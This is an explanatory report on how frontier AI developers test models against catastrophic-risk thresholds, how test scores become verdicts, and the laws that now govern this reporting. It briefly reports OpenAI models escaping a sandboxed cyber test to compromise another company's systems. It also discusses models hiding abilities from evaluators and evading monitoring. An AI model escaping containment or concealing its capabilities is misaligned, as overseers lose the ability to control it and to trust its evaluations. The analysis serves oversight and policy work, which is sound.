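# How AI developers test frontier models against catastrophic-risk thresholds and report results that fall short

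## Capability thresholds and how test results become verdicts

The companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Most of this testing concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In each area, a company decides beforehand on a capability threshold, a level of ability that would call for stronger protections. It sets out its thresholds and its response to each in a policy called a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies, nine of which define capability thresholds. When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (Google calls its version a model card), a report that gives test results and the company's verdict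 on its thresholds.

Developers often conclude that a model falls short of a threshold. In the 2026 card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI wrote, "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." This means only that OpenAI's staff tested particular versions of the models, with particular tools and a particular amount of effort, and judged that the ability they found was below the level their framework describes. The models may still greatly help someone doing AI research. The verdict allows OpenAI to release them without the extra protections attached to that threshold.

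### From a threat to a verdict

A company reaches a verdict in several steps and makes a choice at each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, sets out these steps. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each risk area, such as biology. It requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if a model reaches Critical.

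OpenAI starts from a threat scenario. Its framework covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the scenario for High in biology, a model makes weapons based on known biological agents easier to produce, so terrorist attacks by non-state groups become more likely and more frequent.

The threshold expresses that scenario as a model capability. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field; help for an expert who is designing a dangerous new agent comes under Critical. "Counterfactual" means that help counts only if the novice could not have got it anyway. OpenAI bases that comparison on the tools available in 2021,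 before chatbots came into wide use, so a new model's help can still count even if last year's model already gave the same help. The definition doesn't quantify "meaningful", whether by number of people, months saved or chance of success, so whoever interprets the tests has to supply a number.

No one can test for this ability directly, since that would mean having novices make a weapon. OpenAI therefore uses stand-in tests, or proxies. Its biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon: the first idea, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. In longer tests, called "deep dives", experts probe the model by hand, outside evaluators repeat the work,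 or people try tasks in a real laboratory.

A score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's full ability. This is called elicitation, and it includes prompts, tools, extra attempts and additional training. OpenAI commits to testing at the most capable settings, with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps), and on a variant that almost never refuses, because a refusal lowers the score just as a lack of knowledge does. Outside testers sometimes get such variants too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity organisation's work on an unreleased version of an OpenAI model from which the company had removed the biological safeguards. Even with these measures, OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do when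 others use it.

Finally, staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It weighs all the evidence, including doubts about the tests themselves, so a score above the indicative threshold does not by itself produce a verdict of High, and two careful groups could reach different verdicts from the same scores. The group sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which can reject them. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

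### What the tests consist of

The cheapest biology tests are sets of questions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names two: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge that a malicious actor might want, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. Troubleshooting tests are closer to laboratory work. The model has to find the fault in a failed experiment from a description, sometimes with images, and testers compare its answers with those of trained professionals. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Some participants attempt a task with the model and others with only the internet, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports two contrasting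 results. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% in the other group.) In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different skills. A trial of that size can also miss a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now old.

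Cyber tests need no laboratory, and a computer can usually check the answer. In the standard test, a capture-the-flag puzzle, testers plant a weakness in a program and hide a short string of text behind it, and the model proves that it broke in by producing the string. The Forum's guide acknowledges that such puzzles capture only limited aspects of a real attack. Simulated networks cover more, because the model has to find its own way in, gain higher privileges, and move from machine to machine until it reaches a target. Testers can record how far it got as well as whether it finished. The simulation is supposed to be sealed off from outside systems, but in July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models in an internal cyber test escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

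Autonomy tests measure how much of the work of building AI a model can do without human guidance. SWE-bench has the model fix real bugs from public software projects. METR's RE-Bench gives it research-engineering problems and scales its results against those of human experts. Some newer tests resemble an AI company's daily work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's list of tests for its November 2026 models, which includes shortening the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy. Productivity measures estimate how much more the company's own researchers get done with the model than without it. They matter because OpenAI defines its High threshold here by comparison with giving every researcher a capable human assistant, and a coding test score doesn't show whether a model meets that standard.

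### When a failed test is evidence of safety

A rule-in test is at least as hard as the dangerous task, so a model that passes it has the ability. A rule-out test is easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails it is very unlikely to manage the task itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives a hypothetical example. Human novices score 60% on a developer's multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the developer commits in advance to treating any lower score by the model as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and a reason to test further, because choosing among listed answers is probably much easier than helping someone in a laboratory.

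Failing a stand-in test shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the dangerous task requires the skill being tested. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI testing, points out that the inference fails if there is an unforeseen route to the same harm. In the Frontier Model Forum's example from biology, a model that fails at devising new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. According to *Declare and Justify*, the assumption that the tested skill is necessary is hardest to defend for systems that act on their own, since they may cause the harm by methods that no human would use and that do not require the skill.

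Elicitation also has to be good, because a model can fail a test that it has the ability to pass. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe, notes that a demonstration is enough to show that a dangerous ability exists, but showing that it does not exist requires ruling out that the model is hiding it. One check is to train the model briefly on human demonstrations of the stand-in tasks and see whether it can then do them, though this works only if such training reliably brings out hidden ability. The Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones, and some developers respond by leaving a margin or by treating a result as valid for a limited period. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) includes these limits in its mathematical model of testing, in which testers can at most estimate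 a lower bound on what models can do.

But scores can also be too high. A model with a web browser may look up an answer that the testers wanted it to work out, and OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that this inflates results. One way to avoid this is to test with unpublished material. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model predicts which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. The test is based on 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly.

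### How much a run of failures can show

Suppose now that the test is well chosen and the elicitation good, and that the model fails every time. How low must its true success rate be? If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

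If a model fails all ten of its attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 0.26, and if it fails all of a hundred attempts, the bound is about 0.03. For large *n*, the bound after *n* straight failures is close to 3/*n*. A developer that reports no success in ten attempts has therefore not ruled out, at that confidence level, that the model succeeds one time in four.

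A 26% success rate per attempt can be very useful to an attacker, because someone who tries ten times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. How much retries help depends on the field. A hacker may see within seconds whether a break-in worked, and can often try again easily. In a laboratory, a failed attempt may use up weeks and scarce material, and a novice may not be able to tell that it failed.

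Published error bars do not always reflect this. For its agent card, OpenAI computed confidence intervals by resampling the model's recorded attempts at each problem, and it cautioned that this method can make the intervals too narrow when the pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. If all ten recorded attempts failed, for example, every resample would also consist of failures, and the interval would shrink to a single point at zero, whereas the calculation above allows a pass rate of up to 26%. Resampling attempts also leaves out differences between problems, and even a hundred attempts at one problem reveal little about how the model would do on another.

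### Saturation, and progress that a verdict hides

A test becomes saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two cyber tests. No later model can improve on the ExploitBench score, however much better it is at hacking, but higher scores are still possible on ExploitGym.

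Rule-out tests saturate early, which is hard to avoid because they have to be easy for a failure to be informative, and an improving model soon passes easy tests. The developer can switch to harder tests, which the model fails, but a model that fails a test harder than the threat may still be able to carry out the threat. At this stage, the model passes every test that could have ruled out the dangerous capability and fails every test that could have confirmed it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* recommends that testers split their investment between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe abilities, so that they are not left without a useful test. OpenAI now reports the two kinds separately. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section for tests that bear on the High threshold in biology and another for tests that bear on the Critical threshold.

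A verdict can also stay the same while the evidence for it changes. On the troubleshooting test with the 60% cut-off, for example, a model might score 40%, which rules the ability out, and the developer would publish "below". If its successor scores 70%, the test no longer rules the ability out. The developer might then run an uplift trial, see no clear effect, and publish "below" again. Someone who reads only the verdicts would see no change between the two releases, even though the score rose by 30 points and the developer had to replace the test result with a different kind of evidence, which may be weaker.

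Measurement error makes the later result even harder to interpret. On a test of 50 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The Frontier Model Forum observes that such errors matter little when a model is far below a threshold, since correcting even a large one would not put the model near it. Close to the threshold, a small gain on a test may reflect a real step towards the dangerous ability. A model reported as "below" the threshold could be in either position. When OpenAI updated two of its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it again wrote that neither reached High in self-improvement, but readers could not tell from that statement alone whether the models had come any closer.

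### The four verdicts

Developers phrase their conclusions in various ways, but four verdicts cover most of them.

**Below** means that the developer judges that the model has not reached the threshold. This claim is strong if the model failed a sound rule-out test and much weaker if the developer had to weigh mixed results, but the wording can be identical in both cases. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may reach this verdict when the model has not crossed the indicative threshold on any automated test, and may then recommend no further action.

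A verdict of **cannot rule out** means that the evidence does not settle whether the model has the capability. In August 2026, before the release of Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical cyber capabilities", roughly the ability to attack well-defended systems with little or no human help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company called this a preliminary assessment and had not classified the model as Critical. It still paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. The verdict is usually provisional, and more testing can either confirm the capability or rule it out.

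**Treated as reached** is a precautionary designation, meaning that the developer applies the safeguards for a threshold without asserting that the model has crossed it. OpenAI did this in biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and run code. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards for High anyway. It later treated its GPT-5 reasoning model the same way. The public gets the same protection as under a verdict of High, which is a good argument for deciding early. However, a developer that has already put the safeguards in place has less reason to pay for the slow and expensive trial that would establish whether the model has the capability.

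**Reached** means the developer has determined that a model meets the threshold. In passages of the GPT-6.2 card quoted by thezvi, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets the High threshold" for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. One card can contain different verdicts on two models, and on one model in different areas. The wording for a single area can also change between releases. OpenAI was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, and a few months later it determined that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" that threshold. It made this finding although SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, had found mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological ability.

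## Who asks for the tests, and what works against them

Developers promised governments that they would run these tests before any law required it. In July 2023, seven American companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to test major new models for hacking ability, the ability to copy themselves, and the ability to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They also agreed to publish a report with each significant release, but they had to include dangerous-capability tests only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The commitments set no level of ability at which a company had to act, so under the text a company could find something alarming and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

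METR proposed a policy with thresholds in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. Governments turned the idea into a pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, promised to publish frameworks stating when a severe risk would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contained conditions for halting development. The four without them came from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all signed at Seoul.

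At that summit, 27 countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would have let outsiders compare different companies' claims that their models fall below a threshold. The laws that followed contain no shared thresholds, and each developer still writes its own.

### What the laws require

Two of the four laws below are already in force.

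| Law | Whom it covers | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
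| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2027; outside audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern for the American laws. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it defines and tests for its own thresholds. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card meets this duty, and the developer may redact it for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer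 must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, so the law can cover harms that are too small for the company's own policy. But the law counts such harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a hacker directs at every step may therefore fall outside the definition. The automation of AI research also falls outside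 it, unless it leads to one of those events.

A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish the required documents, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own framework. The statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a below-threshold finding that later proves wrong is not in itself a violation. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the highest EU fine would be at least fifteen times as large. Amendments had reduced the state's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Because the state enforces whatever a developer has promised, developers take on more legal risk when their promises are precise than when they are vague.

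It is also hard to tell which developers the law covers, because outsiders rarely know how much computing power a company used to train a model. The legislature evidently saw this problem, since it told California's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending new definitions, whether anyone but the developer can verify them.

New York's law went through a similar bargain. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker duties in the agreed text to pressure from the technology industry. Earlier versions had fines starting at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text, the New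 York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions and publication duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), that office can make rules, so New York could add detail to the duties without a new statute.

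Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, an outside check that California and New York had left out. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer meets its obligations under the act and assesses its internal controls. This differs from retesting the model, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework and followed its own decision procedure even if the tests were too easy or the elicitation was poor. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* links to checking developers' claims about their models. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty to publish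 a framework may start later than the act's other provisions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 1 January 2028 for that duty.

The EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A provider can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which explains these duties in more detail. Under the Code, the full report on a model goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Companies that sign the Code must define measurable tiers of capability for each systemic risk, including, in a passage METR quotes, at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a model reaches the top tier, the company has to define a higher one.

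### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary the EU Code requires. It uses the legal threshold for severe harm, which is lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

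Much of the rest is the older policy with new labels. The document sorts models into three tiers for most risks. In biology, Tier 2 has the same wording as High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 has the same wording as Critical. The steps before a release are also familiar, from automated tests to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the remaining risk is too high after safeguards, OpenAI does not release the model. The laws require OpenAI to have and follow such a procedure, but they leave the final judgement to OpenAI.

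When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The EU Code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so the new document has a section on it, but that section sets out no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. An outside AI safety researcher similarly told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is in use.

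A model that reaches Tier 2 or Tier 3 for loss of control might defeat the tests meant to detect its abilities. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection "across a variety of evaluation methods", and a Tier 3 model can hide well enough that monitoring cannot rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory too, except for the part on self-improvement.

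OpenAI also says it decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models, and sooner if, for example, further training has materially changed what a model can do. It can skip the regular update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception saves staff from rewriting a report that will soon be superseded, but it also means a report can stay out of date while the older model remains in use.

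### Pressure for outside checks

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was publicly asking governments for more than these laws require. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals meant mainly for the US federal government, says that "self-assessment is not enough." Under the proposals, an independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review that states any disagreement with the developer's main claims. Anthropic expected companies to look for lenient evaluators, so it suggested that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. It also set out several ways to give an agency power to stop a release, for instance if an evaluator had too little time or access, and a way to limit that power by making the agency go to court.

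Anthropic admitted that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company could follow a model through training instead of receiving a nearly finished version shortly before release. They would also depend on the company for access, which is a reason to agree in advance on what they may publish.

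In California, a pledge like this becomes legally binding if the company writes it into the framework that SB 53 requires, and the attorney general can then penalise the company for breaking it. The duty to follow the framework does not cover a pledge made only in an essay or a post.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Six of the largest companies have thus accepted the idea of an outside auditor more than a year before Illinois will require one. But the accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, so a company can withdraw without legal penalty.

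Pressure can also come from a company's own staff, who may know things about the tests that auditors don't. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates on any investigation.

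### Schedules, costs and rivals

Testing takes time, and a company that waits may see a rival release first. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation saves time on question sets and coding puzzles, but much less on expert probing or laboratory trials. A rushed test is more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there, so cutting testing time tends to make a below-threshold result more likely.

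Developers have released some models without a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse. California's law now sets a definition, but a model trained with less computing power can still fall outside it.

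If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must build and run safeguards. Filters strict enough to stop an attacker will sometimes block legitimate requests from biologists or security engineers. The developer may also have to limit who can use the model. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations. A threshold like Critical, which requires safeguards during development, can also delay the company's own research.

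A competitor that ignores such a threshold avoids these costs. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called the change part of a race to the bottom.

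OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that holding back protects the public less once a comparable system is available without safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than its critics suggest, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, and would do so under the same commercial pressure that made the clause attractive.

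In a related change in February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The argument is serious, but any company that believes itself more careful than its rivals can make it, and if they all act on it, none of them pauses. A legal duty that binds all of them would answer the argument, which may help explain why Anthropic asked for such a duty four months later.

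### Whether the incentives decide the verdicts

Developers have reported several times that a model had crossed a threshold, or might have. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. OpenAI also designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, and it found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. If that were the full explanation, developers would hardly ever make such reports.

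Commercial pressure may influence the verdict in close cases, though it does not always produce a below-threshold finding. It would matter most when a model's results are mixed and a crossing would delay a release, and least when the safeguards are already in place, as they were when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Declared crossings cannot show whether pressure decides close cases, because they include only the models for which it did not prevent the finding, and nobody outside the company knows how many borderline models were judged below the threshold. A better test would be to compare the developer's verdict with that of an evaluator who had the same access, especially for models the developer had placed just below the threshold.

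Other critics say the opposite, that companies exaggerate danger because doing so advertises how powerful their models are. This complaint predates the thresholds. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, alleged a political motive, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Anthropic had supported SB 53, which several industry groups opposed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But Anthropic's later proposals would spare smaller competitors, since they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1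 billion in yearly research spending.

Publicity is a more plausible motive when declaring a model dangerous causes a company little disruption. A company that already has its safeguards running can call a model dangerous and sell it the same day. With Astra, OpenAI paused some internal work before it had reached a verdict and then limited the first release, which is more disruption than a company would need to accept if it wanted only headlines.

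## OpenAI's biology tests, from o3 to GPT-6.2

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and placed it below the High threshold in biology. But OpenAI warned in the system card that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. By November 2026 OpenAI was rating its main models High in biology and found it harder to determine whether they had reached Critical.

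### Four tests of o3

OpenAI reported results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. One requires long written answers to sensitive questions about creating a biological threat. Another is a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting. In the third, ProtocolQA, the model reads a laboratory protocol with a planted error and must explain how to fix it. OpenAI adapted this test so that the model answers in its own words. The last test covers tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that people gain from working in a lab and seldom write down.

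o3 did so well on the long-answer test that OpenAI described it as "reaching saturation". On the other three, the model matched or substantially outperformed the human experts whom OpenAI used for comparison. Scores this high can't rule out the dangerous ability. They don't confirm it either, since a novice needs more than correct answers to make a weapon. OpenAI therefore had to rely on something besides the scores to place o3 below High.

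### Stein-Perlman's objection

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that developers' test results mostly did not support their claims of safety. o3 was one of his main examples. He wrote that its results, on their face, suggested the model had dangerous biological abilities, and certainly did not seem to rule them out. OpenAI had not explained how it reached the opposite conclusion, how it estimated from test scores how much the model would help a novice, or what result would have changed its mind.

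Stein-Perlman objected that nobody outside OpenAI could derive the company's published conclusion about o3 from its published scores. He did not claim to have shown that o3 was dangerous. He found the same problem in OpenAI's cyber results. The company said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, yet Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say how many would be sufficient. He made similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

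He also argued that the reported scores were too low. Developers sometimes withheld tools that a real user would have, or counted an answer as wrong because of its format. They often allowed only one attempt at a task, but real users can try several times and keep the best result. One Google DeepMind score on AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. On part of another research test, an Anthropic model had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, compared with 0.21 when Anthropic did. These examples show that the way developers elicit a model's abilities can change its score by far more than the usual difference between one model and the next. However, they come from AI research, so they don't show whether OpenAI underestimated o3 in biology, or by how much.

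If a developer doesn't name a cut-off, no score can disprove its verdict, because it can call each test the model passes too easy and keep reporting "below". OpenAI's framework, published the same month as o3, says that the company sets indicative thresholds in advance. Publishing them with the scores would have let readers see whether o3 had passed any, and if so, why the Safety Advisory Group still judged it to be below High. The omission was more noticeable because OpenAI described the model as "on the cusp", and readers had no way to measure how close it was.

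OpenAI's judgement that o3 was not yet a meaningful help is defensible. The tests consist of short, self-contained questions, whereas making a weapon would take weeks of physical work in which a novice has to notice mistakes and keep track of many details. The 153-person laboratory trial found no significant effect, which is at least compatible with OpenAI's judgement. But if expert-level scores are such a poor guide to real laboratory work, they are also weak grounds for announcing that a model is close to providing meaningful help.

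Stein-Perlman thought companies should easily be able to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. He accepted that better elicitation and outside accountability would take more effort, and he doubted that test results much influenced what companies did. A month later OpenAI did change its safeguards, but its reason was that it could no longer be confident the ability was missing.

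### From missing ability to working safeguards

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology. According to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), the company was concerned that this more scientifically knowledgeable model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But no one had shown that a novice would get further towards a weapon with ChatGPT agent than without it.

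OpenAI had also been uncertain whether o3 reached the High threshold, but had classified it as below. The lack of proof that o3 was dangerous counted in favour of releasing it without the safeguards for High. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, partly because the model was more capable, but also because a lack of proof that it was safe was now enough to require those safeguards. If OpenAI had applied this rule in April, o3's expert-level scores would have made a High designation hard to avoid.

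Stein-Perlman described this change in a second article a few months later. A developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, or that the model is safe even if it has them. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology, so they needed the second argument. To make it, a developer has to stop people from misusing the model through its products and from stealing the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. A thief with the weights could run the model without the developer's filters.

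Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's evidence for the first part was fairly good, though not a complete case for safety. The company relied on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers, and had published an outline of the system with some evidence that it was hard to defeat. He was more critical of the second part. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks without specifying which kinds of attackers it could keep out. He guessed that its security was slightly above the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and thought the third was appropriate for the models of that time.

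If a model really can't help a novice make a weapon, it doesn't matter whether the novice tricks the filter or steals the weights. If it can, the safety case relies on safeguards, and each new way around them weakens the case until the developer closes it. But developers can test a filter directly by attacking it, which is much easier than finding out what thousands of possible novices could achieve in a laboratory.

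The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that gives some evidence of how the safeguards performed in use. After OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Some received step-by-step guides that employees thought high school biology students could follow. Staff kept finding such answers after the release, yet OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. Executives also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would hinder health researchers.

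These reports show that the filters let some harmful answers through, but they don't establish whether GPT-5 met the definition of High. A guide to making a poison may be easy to follow even if the poison falls far short of a weapon that could kill thousands, and the user might have found the same information elsewhere. A developer that raises a rating as a precaution should be able to lower it once the doubt is gone. But it should explain lowering the rating at least as fully as raising it, because the public loses protection if the lower rating is wrong.

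OpenAI used the precautionary designation again the following summer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, treats all three models in the family as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI said it had adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities and called them its most robust yet. The designation had been news a year earlier, when the company applied it to a single flagship product.

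### An 80% cut-off, and what refusals hide

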